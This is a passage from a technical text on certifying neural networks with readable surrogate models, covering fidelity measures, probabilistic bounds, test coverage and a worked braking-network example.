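In the braking example, the engineer would compare the gaps at which the network and the tree start to brake. The comparison assumes that the network has a single such gap at each speed, which she would also have to show. With 32 intervals, the two gaps never differ by more than 3.1 m. The top branch starts to brake at 96.9 m, so the network must start at 93.8 m or more, which satisfies the 90 m requirement.

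If the requirement were 96 m, the tree would still meet it, but with only 0.9 m to spare, which is too little for the engineer to conclude whether the network meets it too. The network would in fact fail, because at 39 m/s it doesn't start to brake until the gap is down to 95.1 m. If the requirement were 94 m, the network would meet it, but the tree's margin of 2.9 m would still be too small for the engineer to conclude that.

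Qin and colleagues call this carrying-over of properties "transference" and state it for any requirement that comes with a score C for how well an output meets it. If g scores at least c and the outputs differ by at most ε, then f scores at least

c − Hε^γ

where the constants H and γ limit how fast the score can change with the output. For requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay at least 5 m away", both constants are 1 when ε is the largest difference at any moment. The engineer then loses exactly ε.

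Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, applied the margin argument to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses 45 networks in place of a 2 GB lookup table. For 27 of these networks, they trained much smaller networks as stand-ins and computed an upper bound ε on the difference in outputs. They then enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε and checked whether each stand-in could reach it. Eighteen stand-ins could not, which established that the corresponding original networks were safe. The test was inconclusive for the other nine networks, and direct checks of the originals found that six were safe and three were not.

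The size of ε separated the eighteen safe networks that passed, where it was at most 0.0254, from the six that did not, where it was at least 0.0369. Xiang and Shao's stand-ins are also networks that nobody can read, so their result supports the logic of the argument but does not show that a readable tree could get ε small enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same kind of margin for surrogates made from parts of the original network. The surrogate's outputs must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's throughout small regions around chosen inputs.

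### Agreement most of the time

Most extracted surrogates come with neither an equality nor a guaranteed margin, only with a rate of disagreement. That still supports a weaker conclusion:

P(f violates) ≤ P(g violates) + P(f differs from g)

Suppose the network violates the requirement on some input. If the surrogate gives the same output, it violates the requirement too; otherwise, the two disagree. Every violation by the network therefore falls under at least one of the two terms on the right.

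Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version for automata. If the extracted automaton never violates the property, the first term is zero, and the network violates the property with probability at most ε, the extraction's bound on disagreement. This conclusion holds with the same confidence as that bound, 1 − δ. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use the inequality to bound a network's error rate by adding its disagreement with a simpler model to a statistical bound on the simpler model's errors. Measuring the disagreement requires no labelled data because it only compares the two models' outputs. They choose the simpler models for their tight statistical bounds, not their readability, but one of their theories covers decision trees.

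Qin and colleagues combine the probability with a margin. If g scores at least c except with probability δ₁, and the outputs are within ε of each other except with probability δ₂, then f scores at least c − Hε^γ except with probability δ₁ + δ₂. They also explain that two systems can satisfy a requirement equally often but fail on entirely different inputs, in which case a reviewer who read the rules of one would learn little about the other. The engineer therefore has to compare the outputs input by input.

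All three probabilities must refer to the same inputs, in the same proportions. The tree and the braking network disagree on 0.78% of evenly spread inputs, but only 2.5% of these inputs have speeds above 39 m/s. If all the disagreements were at those speeds, the rate there would be 31%. The overall figure does not rule this out, although the actual rate is about 1.3%. An engineer who proves something about the tree at high speeds therefore cannot get a valid bound for the network at those speeds by adding the average disagreement over all speeds.

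A disagreement rate of 0.78% is also not small for a system that makes decisions continuously. A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the inputs it receives are distributed like the test inputs, that rate allows up to 281 disagreements an hour on average, and any of them could be a failure to brake. The true number of failures for the 90 m requirement is zero, but the overall rate cannot show this. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) remark in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, about statistical guarantees in general, that an average does not exclude failures.

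Zhao and colleagues mention a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, in line with the strictest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. To disagree with the network that rarely, a surrogate tree with level thresholds would need 5,000 leaves, while one with sloping lines would need 50. At ten decisions a second, a bound of 10⁻⁴ would still allow three or four failures an hour.

### When only one kind of error is dangerous

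The 90 m requirement only forbids failing to brake. If the network brakes when the tree doesn't, it may annoy the driver, but it can't violate this requirement. The engineer therefore needs to show only half of the agreement claim, that the network brakes whenever the tree does.

She can design the tree for this purpose by setting each threshold at the network's lowest braking gap within the speed interval. The top branch then brakes under 93.8 m, which still meets the requirement. Overall disagreement roughly doubles, from 0.78% to about 1.5%, but in every case the network brakes and the tree doesn't. The less faithful tree supports a stronger argument because the second term of the inequality now counts only dangerous disagreements, of which there are none.

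A requirement not to brake without cause needs the converse, that the tree brakes whenever the network does. A requirement like SMIRK's, to brake if and only if a collision is imminent, needs both conditions, though the engineer can use a separate tree for each.

Gauffriau and colleagues develop a one-sided guarantee for surrogates in the aviation sense, where a network replaces a slow calculation. The network must never underestimate the original function, such as one that calculates the braking distance of an autonomous vehicle. The guarantee depends on the original function being monotonic, meaning that it never falls as its inputs rise, so its highest value in any box of inputs is at the upper corner.

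*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses one-sided agreement for networks that accept or reject sequences. If the automaton accepts everything the network accepts, and the requirement permits everything the automaton accepts, then the network accepts nothing forbidden. This holds even if the automaton also accepts many sequences that the network rejects. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, that shows a fault in the network only if running the network confirms that it accepts the sequence too.

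They also tested how well this finds faults, using 138 requirements for 30 networks and a limit of ten minutes per check. Extracting an automaton first and then checking it against the requirement revealed faults in 30 cases. A second method checked each draft of the automaton during extraction and ran the network on every suspected violation, which revealed faults in 109 cases. Testing the network on random sequences revealed faults in 122. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first method, because its checks took 444 seconds on average and many presumably ran out of time. Still, it suggests that checking a finished surrogate without also running the network is a poor way to find the network's faults.

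The automata did make the faults easier to understand. Counterexamples from the second method averaged 11 symbols, compared with 111 for random testing. In 81 of the 109 cases, Khmelnitsky and colleagues could trace the fault to a loop in the automaton, and repeating the loop produced further errors in the network.

### Tracing backwards

So far, the trace has run forwards, from a requirement to the software. Engineers also trace backwards, from the software to the requirements, to find functions that nobody asked for. With a surrogate, this check can fail without anyone noticing.

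A second braking network could be identical to the first except that it does not brake when the speed is between 20 and 21 m/s and the gap is between 10 and 11 m. This flaw covers 0.025% of the input range, and a tree with one threshold per speed interval cannot represent it. The extracted tree has practically the same 64 leaves as before, and its fidelity falls from 99.22% to 99.19%. The reviewer can still trace every leaf to a requirement and every requirement to a leaf, so the record looks just like that of the sound network.

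The opposite mismatch is much easier to catch. If the tree contains a strange rule that the network does not follow, the reviewer can see the rule and ask the engineer to run the network on a few matching inputs. If only the network behaves strangely, nothing in the tree prompts the reviewer to ask. The flaw adds only 0.025 percentage points to the disagreement rate, where nobody has to justify it.

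Whether one-sided agreement helps here depends on its direction. To find unjustified braking, the reviewer needs a tree that brakes whenever the network does, so that all of the network's braking falls under some branch she has read. With the lowered thresholds, the network instead brakes whenever the tree does. This supports the requirement to brake, but the network may also brake in other situations that no trace covers.

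Mayr and colleagues suggest instead extracting an automaton that describes only the network's violations of a given requirement. If the automaton is empty, the network probably meets the requirement, within the usual statistical limits. If it isn't, the network certainly violates the requirement, and the automaton describes how in a readable form. This method could reveal the flaw in the second braking network, which conflicts with a requirement to brake. It would not reveal that a network also brakes for billboards if nobody had written a requirement about needless braking.

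Engineers could also record each disagreement and ask for an explanation of it. If they tested the second braking network on 10,000 evenly spread inputs, the network and the tree would disagree on about 81. About 78 of these would lie within 3.1 m of a threshold, where the tree's steps cut across the network's smooth boundary. The other two or three would lie more than 15 m from any threshold that applies to them, in a region where the car must obviously brake. Engineers could easily spot these two or three on a plot of speed against gap, but they could not draw such a plot for a network that takes camera images.

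## How well can fidelity be measured?

To support the claim that a surrogate agrees with its network, an engineer has to measure fidelity. There are several ways to do this, and a surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the network f outputs labels, such as "brake" and "don't brake", the usual measure is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate g gives the same label:

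A = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test inputs, and 1[…] is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. The 99.22% for the braking tree with 32 speed intervals is a share of matching labels.

A surrogate can match a network on a high share of inputs and still be useless when one label is rare. If a network brakes in one situation out of 1,000, a surrogate that never brakes matches it 99.9% of the time. One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each label, a method that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes in its review of evaluation methods for explainable AI. This surrogate would then score 100% where the network doesn't brake and 0% where it does.

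For numerical outputs, engineers use the typical size of the difference (the root mean square error, RMSE) or R²:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²]

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the network's average output. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the network exactly and 0 if it does no better than a constant output of f̄. These measures are useful for classifiers too. As Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same label, so two models can agree on every label and still differ widely in confidence. Readers should also check which way a score runs, because *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses "fidelity" for the average error itself, and there a lower fidelity is better.

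Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra write formulas that imitate 32 models of stroke outcomes, using only the models' predictions. The mean R² was 0.976 across all 32 models and 0.941 across the eight neural networks. The formulas for the networks differed from them by an average of 0.269 in log-odds, which is enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. A formula can therefore have an R² above 0.9 and still differ from the model by an amount that a doctor would notice. The formulas had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not read one at a glance.

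### Averages and worst cases

All of these measures are averages, so a small region of inputs has little influence on them. Burger demonstrated this on a two-dimensional toy problem by fitting a local surrogate, in this case a simple formula, to a small network's outputs around each of 50 inputs on its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole area but 0.109 close to the input that the surrogate was meant to explain. Only about 4% of the sampled points lay that close, so the errors there barely affected the average.

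The worst-case error avoids this problem:

M = max D(f(x), g(x)) over all x in C

In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) propose comparing a model with a reference model that experts already consider safe. Their measure is the maximum of D, the distance between the two models' outputs, over a set of inputs C. They want C to contain every input the model could conceivably receive, even very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. If both models are decision trees, a computer can find the maximum exactly by comparing every pair of overlapping leaves. This method isn't available for a neural network. Testing sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on the maximum, since a worse disagreement may lie between the samples.

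Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation between the two models as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger, because the models may differ for good reasons. In one case, they found that an income-prediction model gave oddly low scores within a narrow range of capital losses, probably in error.

Engineers can also weight each disagreement by the harm it could do:

H = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)]

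The weights w have to come from the hazard analysis, because neither the network nor the surrogate contains any information about harm. For example, if the braking network fails to brake when the gap is already shorter than the car's stopping distance, w could be the difference in metres. Otherwise, w would be zero.

The following table uses these measures to compare the 32-interval tree with the original braking network and with the flawed one, which does not brake at speeds between 20 and 21 m/s when the gap is between 10 and 11 m. For yes-or-no outputs, the deviation D can only be "same" or "different", so the table instead gives the largest distance between a disagreement and the tree's braking threshold.

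| Measure | Original network | Flawed network |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 99.22% | 99.19% |
| R² (brake = 1, don't brake = 0) | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| Worst disagreement | 3.1 m from the threshold | 16.6 m from the threshold |
| Harm-weighted disagreement | 0 | 3.9 mm |

The flaw hardly changes the first two measures, but it makes the worst disagreement five times as large. With these weights, any harm-weighted figure above zero means that the network fails to brake on at least one input where it has to. The figure is very small because it is still an average over all inputs.

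### What a test without disagreements can prove

Suppose the engineer tests n independent inputs and finds no disagreement at all. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the rate were any higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, when n is above 30. A surgeon who has never damaged a bile duct in 300 operations can only conclude that the risk is probably below 1%.

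By the same rule, finding no disagreement on 10,000 inputs supports the claim that the disagreement rate is at most 0.03%. The flaw in the second braking network covers 0.025% of the input range, so it is slightly too small for such a test to rule out. If the inputs were drawn uniformly at random, the test would miss the flaw about 8% of the time.

The bound rises with each disagreement, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. For the 32-interval tree, the engineer would expect about 78 disagreements in 10,000 inputs, which would give an upper bound of about 0.94%.

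Safety targets can be far stricter than this. *AC 25.1309-1*, a US advisory circular on aircraft systems, limits "major" failure conditions to an average of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and catastrophic ones to 10⁻⁹. Suppose a network that makes ten decisions a second had to meet the 10⁻⁵ target, and every disagreement with the surrogate counted as a failure. At 36,000 decisions an hour, the target allows 10⁻⁵/36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ disagreements per decision. To show that the network meets that rate, the engineer would need 3/(2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, samples with no disagreements.

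Existing aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for conventional software and demand a rigorous development process instead, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. But Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for machine-learning components, and argues that a failure probability makes sense for them. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so its probability of failure is the probability of receiving an input it gets wrong. The same reasoning applies to disagreements between a network and its surrogate.

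Counting every disagreement as a failure is pessimistic. In Pai's example, a network detects No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, and further software confirms a sign only if the network detects it in enough of 12 images. The safety analysis allows the component to miss roughly one sign in 5,000. If six detections were enough and misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and the component would still meet this target. But consecutive images look alike, so misses tend to come in runs, and the tolerable miss rate per image would be lower.

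Measuring fidelity requires no human labels, which would be infeasible to collect for eleven billion tests. Liu and Yang, for example, could include patients whose outcomes were unknown. A small network that runs a million times a second would process 1.1 × 10¹⁰ inputs in about three hours. An image network that processes 1,000 images a second would need about four months on one machine, or a little more than a day on a hundred.

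Finding the right inputs is harder. A car with a camera that takes ten images a second would have to drive for 300,000 hours to collect that many, and those images still would not be independent. The bound also holds only if inputs occur in the same proportions in use as in the test.

A clean result also requires a surrogate that almost never disagrees with the network. The braking tree would need 900 million speed intervals with level thresholds, or 15,000 with sloping lines, just to bring its disagreement rate down to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For most readable surrogates, then, the disagreement rate is a bigger obstacle than the number of tests. It is already too high, and further testing would only measure it more precisely. Clean results are more realistic if the engineer counts only dangerous disagreements. The braking tree should have none with the lowered thresholds from the last section.

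### How closely imitators match in practice

Experiments on knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", suggest that a surrogate may not match a network closely even when it is flexible enough to represent it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. With small networks for handwritten digits and plenty of training images, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With larger networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, they agreed on only about 77%. In another experiment, students imitated the combined output of five networks, and agreement reached 86% with the best of many ways to vary the training images.

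The students did not match their teachers even on the images used for the imitation, so too little training data was not the main cause. In one experiment, agreement on these images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. From a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights, the student still got stuck in a poor solution. From three eighths of the way, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student could therefore match its teacher almost perfectly, but ordinary training from random weights did not find that solution.

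Some of the agreement between students and their teacher is coincidental, because two competent networks agree on many inputs where both are right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students to imitate a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as well as its own students did.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, confirmed this with over 4,000 trained models. The next table shows how often students disagreed with a teacher of the same architecture when imitation made up 90% of the training objective, alongside the figures for networks that learned the task without a teacher.

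| Task | Student vs teacher | Independent network vs teacher |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommands) | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 18.0% | 19.2% |

Imitation made almost no difference to agreement on photographs. Where it did raise agreement noticeably, the increase was mostly on the teacher's mistakes. With teachers trained on heavily varied photographs, for example, agreement on mistakes rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern because developers normally distil a network to deploy the student. It is an advantage, however, in a surrogate that only a reviewer uses.

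*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier papers, including the one by Stanton and colleagues, as evidence that students often agree with their teachers less than expected on test examples. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), distillation improved the accuracy of some students more than others, but all of them agreed with their teachers about equally often. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a surrogate's good test results that it resembles the network.

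These students are networks, so the findings apply only partly to readable surrogates. A greedy algorithm like TREPAN does not use gradient descent, so it can't get stuck in quite this way. Its trees usually differ from the network because they are too small. Soft trees learn by gradient descent and may have both problems. In either case, the engineer has to measure fidelity, because she can't infer it from what the surrogate could represent.

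### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the task

High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy on the task either. Jackson Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts insurance costs, and the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so the surrogate captured none of the 0.09 gain that justified using the network.

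The size of the drop may be unreliable. If all the figures came from the same inputs and both linear models were the best fits, a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for insurance costs. The surrogate may not have been the best linear fit, or the test data may have differed from the training data. Still, the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed could easily include the part that made the network more accurate than a linear model.

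Eshbaugh's second real-world experiment trained a network to predict California house prices in areas within the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the richest and poorest areas as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest areas, but fell to 0.29 in the poorest. The network predicted prices much better than its linear surrogate in the middle range, but worse in the richest areas, where its typical error was 0.93 against the surrogate's 0.84. A reviewer who checked only the surrogate's predictions there would have judged the network too favourably.

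Whether a safety claim requires fidelity or accuracy depends on what the claim is about. "Above 39 m/s, the network brakes whenever the gap is under 90 m" is a claim about the network's behaviour. To support it with a surrogate, an engineer needs fidelity at those speeds and gaps, but no human labels. Because the claim allows no exceptions, she also needs a worst-case or one-sided measure. To explain why a car failed to brake in a particular incident, she needs high fidelity near the input from that incident, and average fidelity across other situations hardly matters.

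The SMIRK requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% is different, because it depends on whether the network's answers match what is really on the road. Checking it requires labelled test images, and an engineer who has them can measure the network's exact accuracy on those images directly, so the surrogate is of little help. If the surrogate were right on 93% of the images and agreed with the network on 99%, the engineer would know only that the network was right on between 92% and 94%.

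Many requirements combine both kinds of claim. To show that a car brakes if and only if a collision is imminent, an engineer must translate "imminent" into speeds and gaps. After checking that translation against physics and crash data, she can use the surrogate to examine whether the network brakes at exactly those speeds and gaps. If the translation is wrong, the reviewer will approve an unsafe car even if the surrogate matches the network on every input.

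## Which inputs does the evidence cover?

A fidelity figure applies only to the inputs on which an engineer compared the surrogate with the network. If those inputs leave out a dangerous situation, she can't tell from the figure how closely the surrogate matches the network there. She therefore needs to know how much of the network's operating range her comparison covers. However, "coverage" has several meanings in certification, and a high score on one of them may be unrelated to how much of that range she compared.

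### Requirements, operating conditions and code

Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that have both an implementation and a test. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), developers under DO-178C must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results.

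Coverage of operating conditions depends on the data. EASA and the company Daedalean studied a network that detects runways and recommended that the data cover the whole concept of operations, which describes where and how the system will operate. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises their advice.

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain why DO-178C calls for code coverage in addition to requirements coverage. If the tests written for the requirements never reach a piece of code, that code may do something unintended, or a requirement or test may be missing. They consider full code coverage achievable for a neural network but unrepresentative.

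Code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a test set exercises a neural network. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten random inputs ran 100% of the code of every network in the study, but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of them, and at most 1.5% in three networks that classify photographs. The paper therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later variants, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well such measures work for language models. Researchers still argue about these measures, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of a single variant. Even a test set that activates every neuron can miss the combination of activations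 that causes a failure.

### A faulty pocket

A third braking network behaves like the original, except that it does not brake when the speed is between 38 and 40 m/s and the gap is between 5 and 10 m. A car that brakes on time never reaches this combination of speed and gap unless an obstacle suddenly appears at close range, for example when a lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car.

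The pocket makes up 0.25% of evenly spread inputs. The tree with 32 speed intervals brakes throughout the pocket, so its fidelity there is zero, but its overall fidelity falls only from 99.22% to 98.97%.

All three kinds of coverage can nevertheless be complete. The requirement to brake above 39 m/s when the gap is under 90 m traces to the tree's top branch, and a test at 39.5 m/s and 50 m passes. If the engineer divides the input range into 40 cells of 10 m/s by 10 m, each cell contains about 250 of her 10,000 evenly spread samples. Running 64 tests, one for each leaf, covers every branch of the tree. If she picks those 64 inputs at random within their leaves, there is a 92% chance that none lies in the pocket.

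Running every branch of the tree also does not show which parts of the network the tests exercised. At 39 m/s, inputs with gaps of 50 m and 7 m take the same branch of the tree, but the network brakes at 50 m and not at 7 m, so it must be computing something different in the two cases.

About 25 of the 10,000 evenly spread samples fall inside the pocket, and the engineer could find them by checking each of the roughly 103 disagreements. Recorded driving is much less helpful. If pocket inputs make up 0.01% of it, 10,000 samples contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. She would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one. A larger tree could give the pocket its own leaf, but pruning would probably remove a leaf supported by a single sample.

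Ordinary leaves can have the same shortage of samples. Suppose that 0.1% of recorded inputs reach the leaf that brakes above 38.75 m/s, so 10,000 samples include about ten of them. If the network agrees with the tree on all ten, the engineer can only conclude that the disagreement rate in that leaf is probably below 26%. Evenly spaced inputs can also leave a leaf with too few samples. At speeds below 1.25 m/s, the tree brakes only if the gap is under 2.4 cm, and only about one in 131,000 evenly spaced inputs reaches that leaf.

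She can solve this by drawing a fixed number of inputs inside each leaf. At 300 inputs per leaf, the 64-leaf tree needs 19,200 runs of the network, and about 15 of the inputs drawn in the top braking leaf would fall in the pocket. Farooq and Iqbal extracted drone trees with 1,800 leaves, which would need 540,000 runs per drone.

### Rules that state where they apply

Some explanation methods report coverage along with each rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, start from one input x and look for a rule A, such as "speed above 36 m/s and gap under 80 m", that is enough to fix the network's answer. They define two quantities:

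precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for inputs z from D that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the probability that an input from D satisfies A

D is the distribution the method samples from. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it draws enough samples to estimate which candidates are most precise and keeps the best ten. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that pass the threshold with high confidence.

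For neural networks on three tabular datasets, the anchors averaged 93.4% to 96.7% precision on test data and 1.1% to 16.6% coverage. The anchors for a network that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend had both the lowest precision and the lowest coverage. Their average precision was below the 95% threshold, presumably because the method had estimated precision on different data. Anchors can become very narrow near a decision boundary or for rare classes. One anchor for a borderline income prediction has nine conditions, including age, occupation and country.

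A reader can cover more cases by using several anchors together. On the prisoner data, a single anchor for a boosted-tree model (which adds up the outputs of many small trees) covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen anchors covered about half. Stating the coverage seems to stop people from over-applying a rule. In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for an income model made predictions for 43% of new cases, all of them correct, while those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89%, of which 68% were correct.

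However, a rule with high precision can still contain a faulty pocket. On evenly spread inputs, the rule "speed above 36 m/s and gap under 80 m" has 8% coverage and 96.9% precision for the third braking network. It therefore qualifies as an anchor for braking, although it contains the entire pocket.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general version of this point. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label a random sample of other inputs more than the explained prediction alone does. If the model can be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with precision below 100% is uninformative, because the exceptions can lie anywhere inside the rule. Collecting any finite number of non-overlapping anchors does not help. Anchors become informative if their precision is 100% or if the reader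 knows that the model is a tree of limited depth.

The theorem is about what a reader can rule out with certainty. An anchor with 96.9% precision still supports a statistical claim about inputs from the same distribution, and Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability arguments to future work. But the engineer needs certainty when a requirement allows no exceptions.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked how often anchors have exceptions. They translated boosted-tree models into logical constraints and used a solver to look for any input that satisfies an anchor but gets a different label. On four datasets, between 80.5% and 99.7% of the anchors had such an input; on a fifth, only 3% did. These exceptions do not contradict the anchors, which allow a 5% exception rate, and a solver may pick inputs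 that never occur in practice. But in a small example with animals, one exception was in the dataset. The anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", which also fits a toad, and the model classified the toad as an amphibian.

### When the inputs change

Fidelity can also fall without any change to the network or the surrogate. As Burger sets out, the overall disagreement is a weighted average over separate regions:

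D = Σ μ(Aₖ) · Dₖ

where μ(Aₖ) is the share of inputs in region Aₖ and Dₖ is the disagreement there. If the car moves to roads where pocket inputs make up 1% of driving instead of 0.01%, the disagreement rate rises by about one percentage point.

If the engineer can limit the shift so that no input becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the disagreement rate grows by at most a factor of c. With c = 100, as in this example, an upper bound of 0.03% becomes 3%. The bound does not cover inputs that the test distribution left out, because no finite c exists for them.

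Shifts in the inputs greatly reduced fidelity in some measured cases but not in others. In the house-price experiment in *Faithful to What?*, for example, fidelity fell sharply in the poorest areas but not in the richest. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared trained models with versions that had simplified internal representations. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, such as programs in a language new to the models. A reviewer who relied on the simplified versions would often have underestimated how well the originals handled unfamiliar data.

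Generated inputs can include cases that could never occur. Burger added random noise to five features in a census dataset, and about 73% of the generated inputs were impossible. Capital gains and capital losses are both zero for most people in the dataset, so the noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible inputs, but it also can't produce situations that nobody recorded. An engineer who reports 10,000 generated samples should therefore also report how many of them could occur.

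### Dividing up the operating conditions

Aravantinos and Diehl propose a "domain coverage model", a document that links a high-level requirement to the dataset by dividing the requirement's domain into parts. For example, the domain of "Recognise obstacles in an urban context" might include parts for one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers trace every image to the part it belongs to, and every part to the requirement. When the network works directly on sensor data, this division closely resembles the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Writing the document can also reveal misunderstandings, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

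Aravantinos and Diehl also give a rule for choosing the level of detail. If too many images trace to one part, the part is too broad to justify any particular image. If too few do, the part is too narrow and engineers will not be able to cover it. They don't define "too many" or "too few", and they allow engineers to adjust the model after collecting the data.

This rule could do harm for rare hazards. Few recordings would trace to a part that covers high speeds and very short gaps, so an engineer might merge it with a broader part and overlook those conditions. She should collect more data for it instead. A SAFECOMP reviewer objected more broadly that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. That is correct, since the model only organises data, but engineers could also use its parts to organise comparisons between the network and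 a surrogate.

For the third braking network, this works well:

| Region | Share of evenly spread inputs | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 100% | 98.97% |
| Speeds above 30 m/s | 25% | 97.6% |
| Speeds above 30 m/s, gaps under 10 m | 2.5% | 90% |
| The pocket | 0.25% | 0% |

The region in the third row is one of the 40 cells, and its fidelity is 90%. In every other cell, fidelity is above 96%, and the disagreements lie along the braking boundary. This cell is not near the boundary, so its fidelity should be 100%, and an engineer has good reason to investigate the difference.

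The method depends on how finely she divides the range. A 1 m/s by 1 m pocket of disagreement would lower the cell's fidelity by only one percentage point, and only a proof for the whole cell could rule out pockets between the samples. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with ten divisions each would give ten billion cells, so for most networks engineers have to choose the regions by judgement.

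### Sampling where a failure would be dangerous

The engineer could use hazard analysis to choose test inputs, concentrating on those where the gap is at least 50 m shorter than the car's stopping distance. These make up 6.9% of the input range, and the pocket takes up 3.6% of them. With 82 random samples from this region, she has a 95% chance of hitting the pocket at least once. The same chance would take about 30,000 samples of recorded driving. Weighting disagreements by harm after the test can't replace this sampling, because a test set with no pocket inputs contains no disagreements from the pocket to weight.

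She can't read an operational failure rate directly from such a sample, because pocket inputs are about 360 times as common in it as in recorded driving. To estimate the rate, she has to multiply the disagreement in each region by that region's share of real driving, which she may not know accurately. Hazard-based sampling also finds only the kinds of failure that someone thought of, so samples with very short gaps would never show that a network brakes for no reason on an empty road. For a camera network, somebody also has to stage or simulate the dangerous scenes.

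### Using disagreements to find edge cases

Disagreements between two models can also show engineers which inputs to examine. In *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza tried this with a small network that detects faults in the compressed-air unit of a metro train. They trained a decision tree on the same data and repeatedly increased the weight of the faults it missed, until it missed only one. This made the tree raise many more false alarms than the network. They then built a joint tree that shows where the two models differ, and compared both models with the correct labels.

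| Outcome on the test data | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 298,237 |
| Only the tree wrong | 3,737 |
| Only the network wrong | 137 |
| Both wrong | 1,279 |

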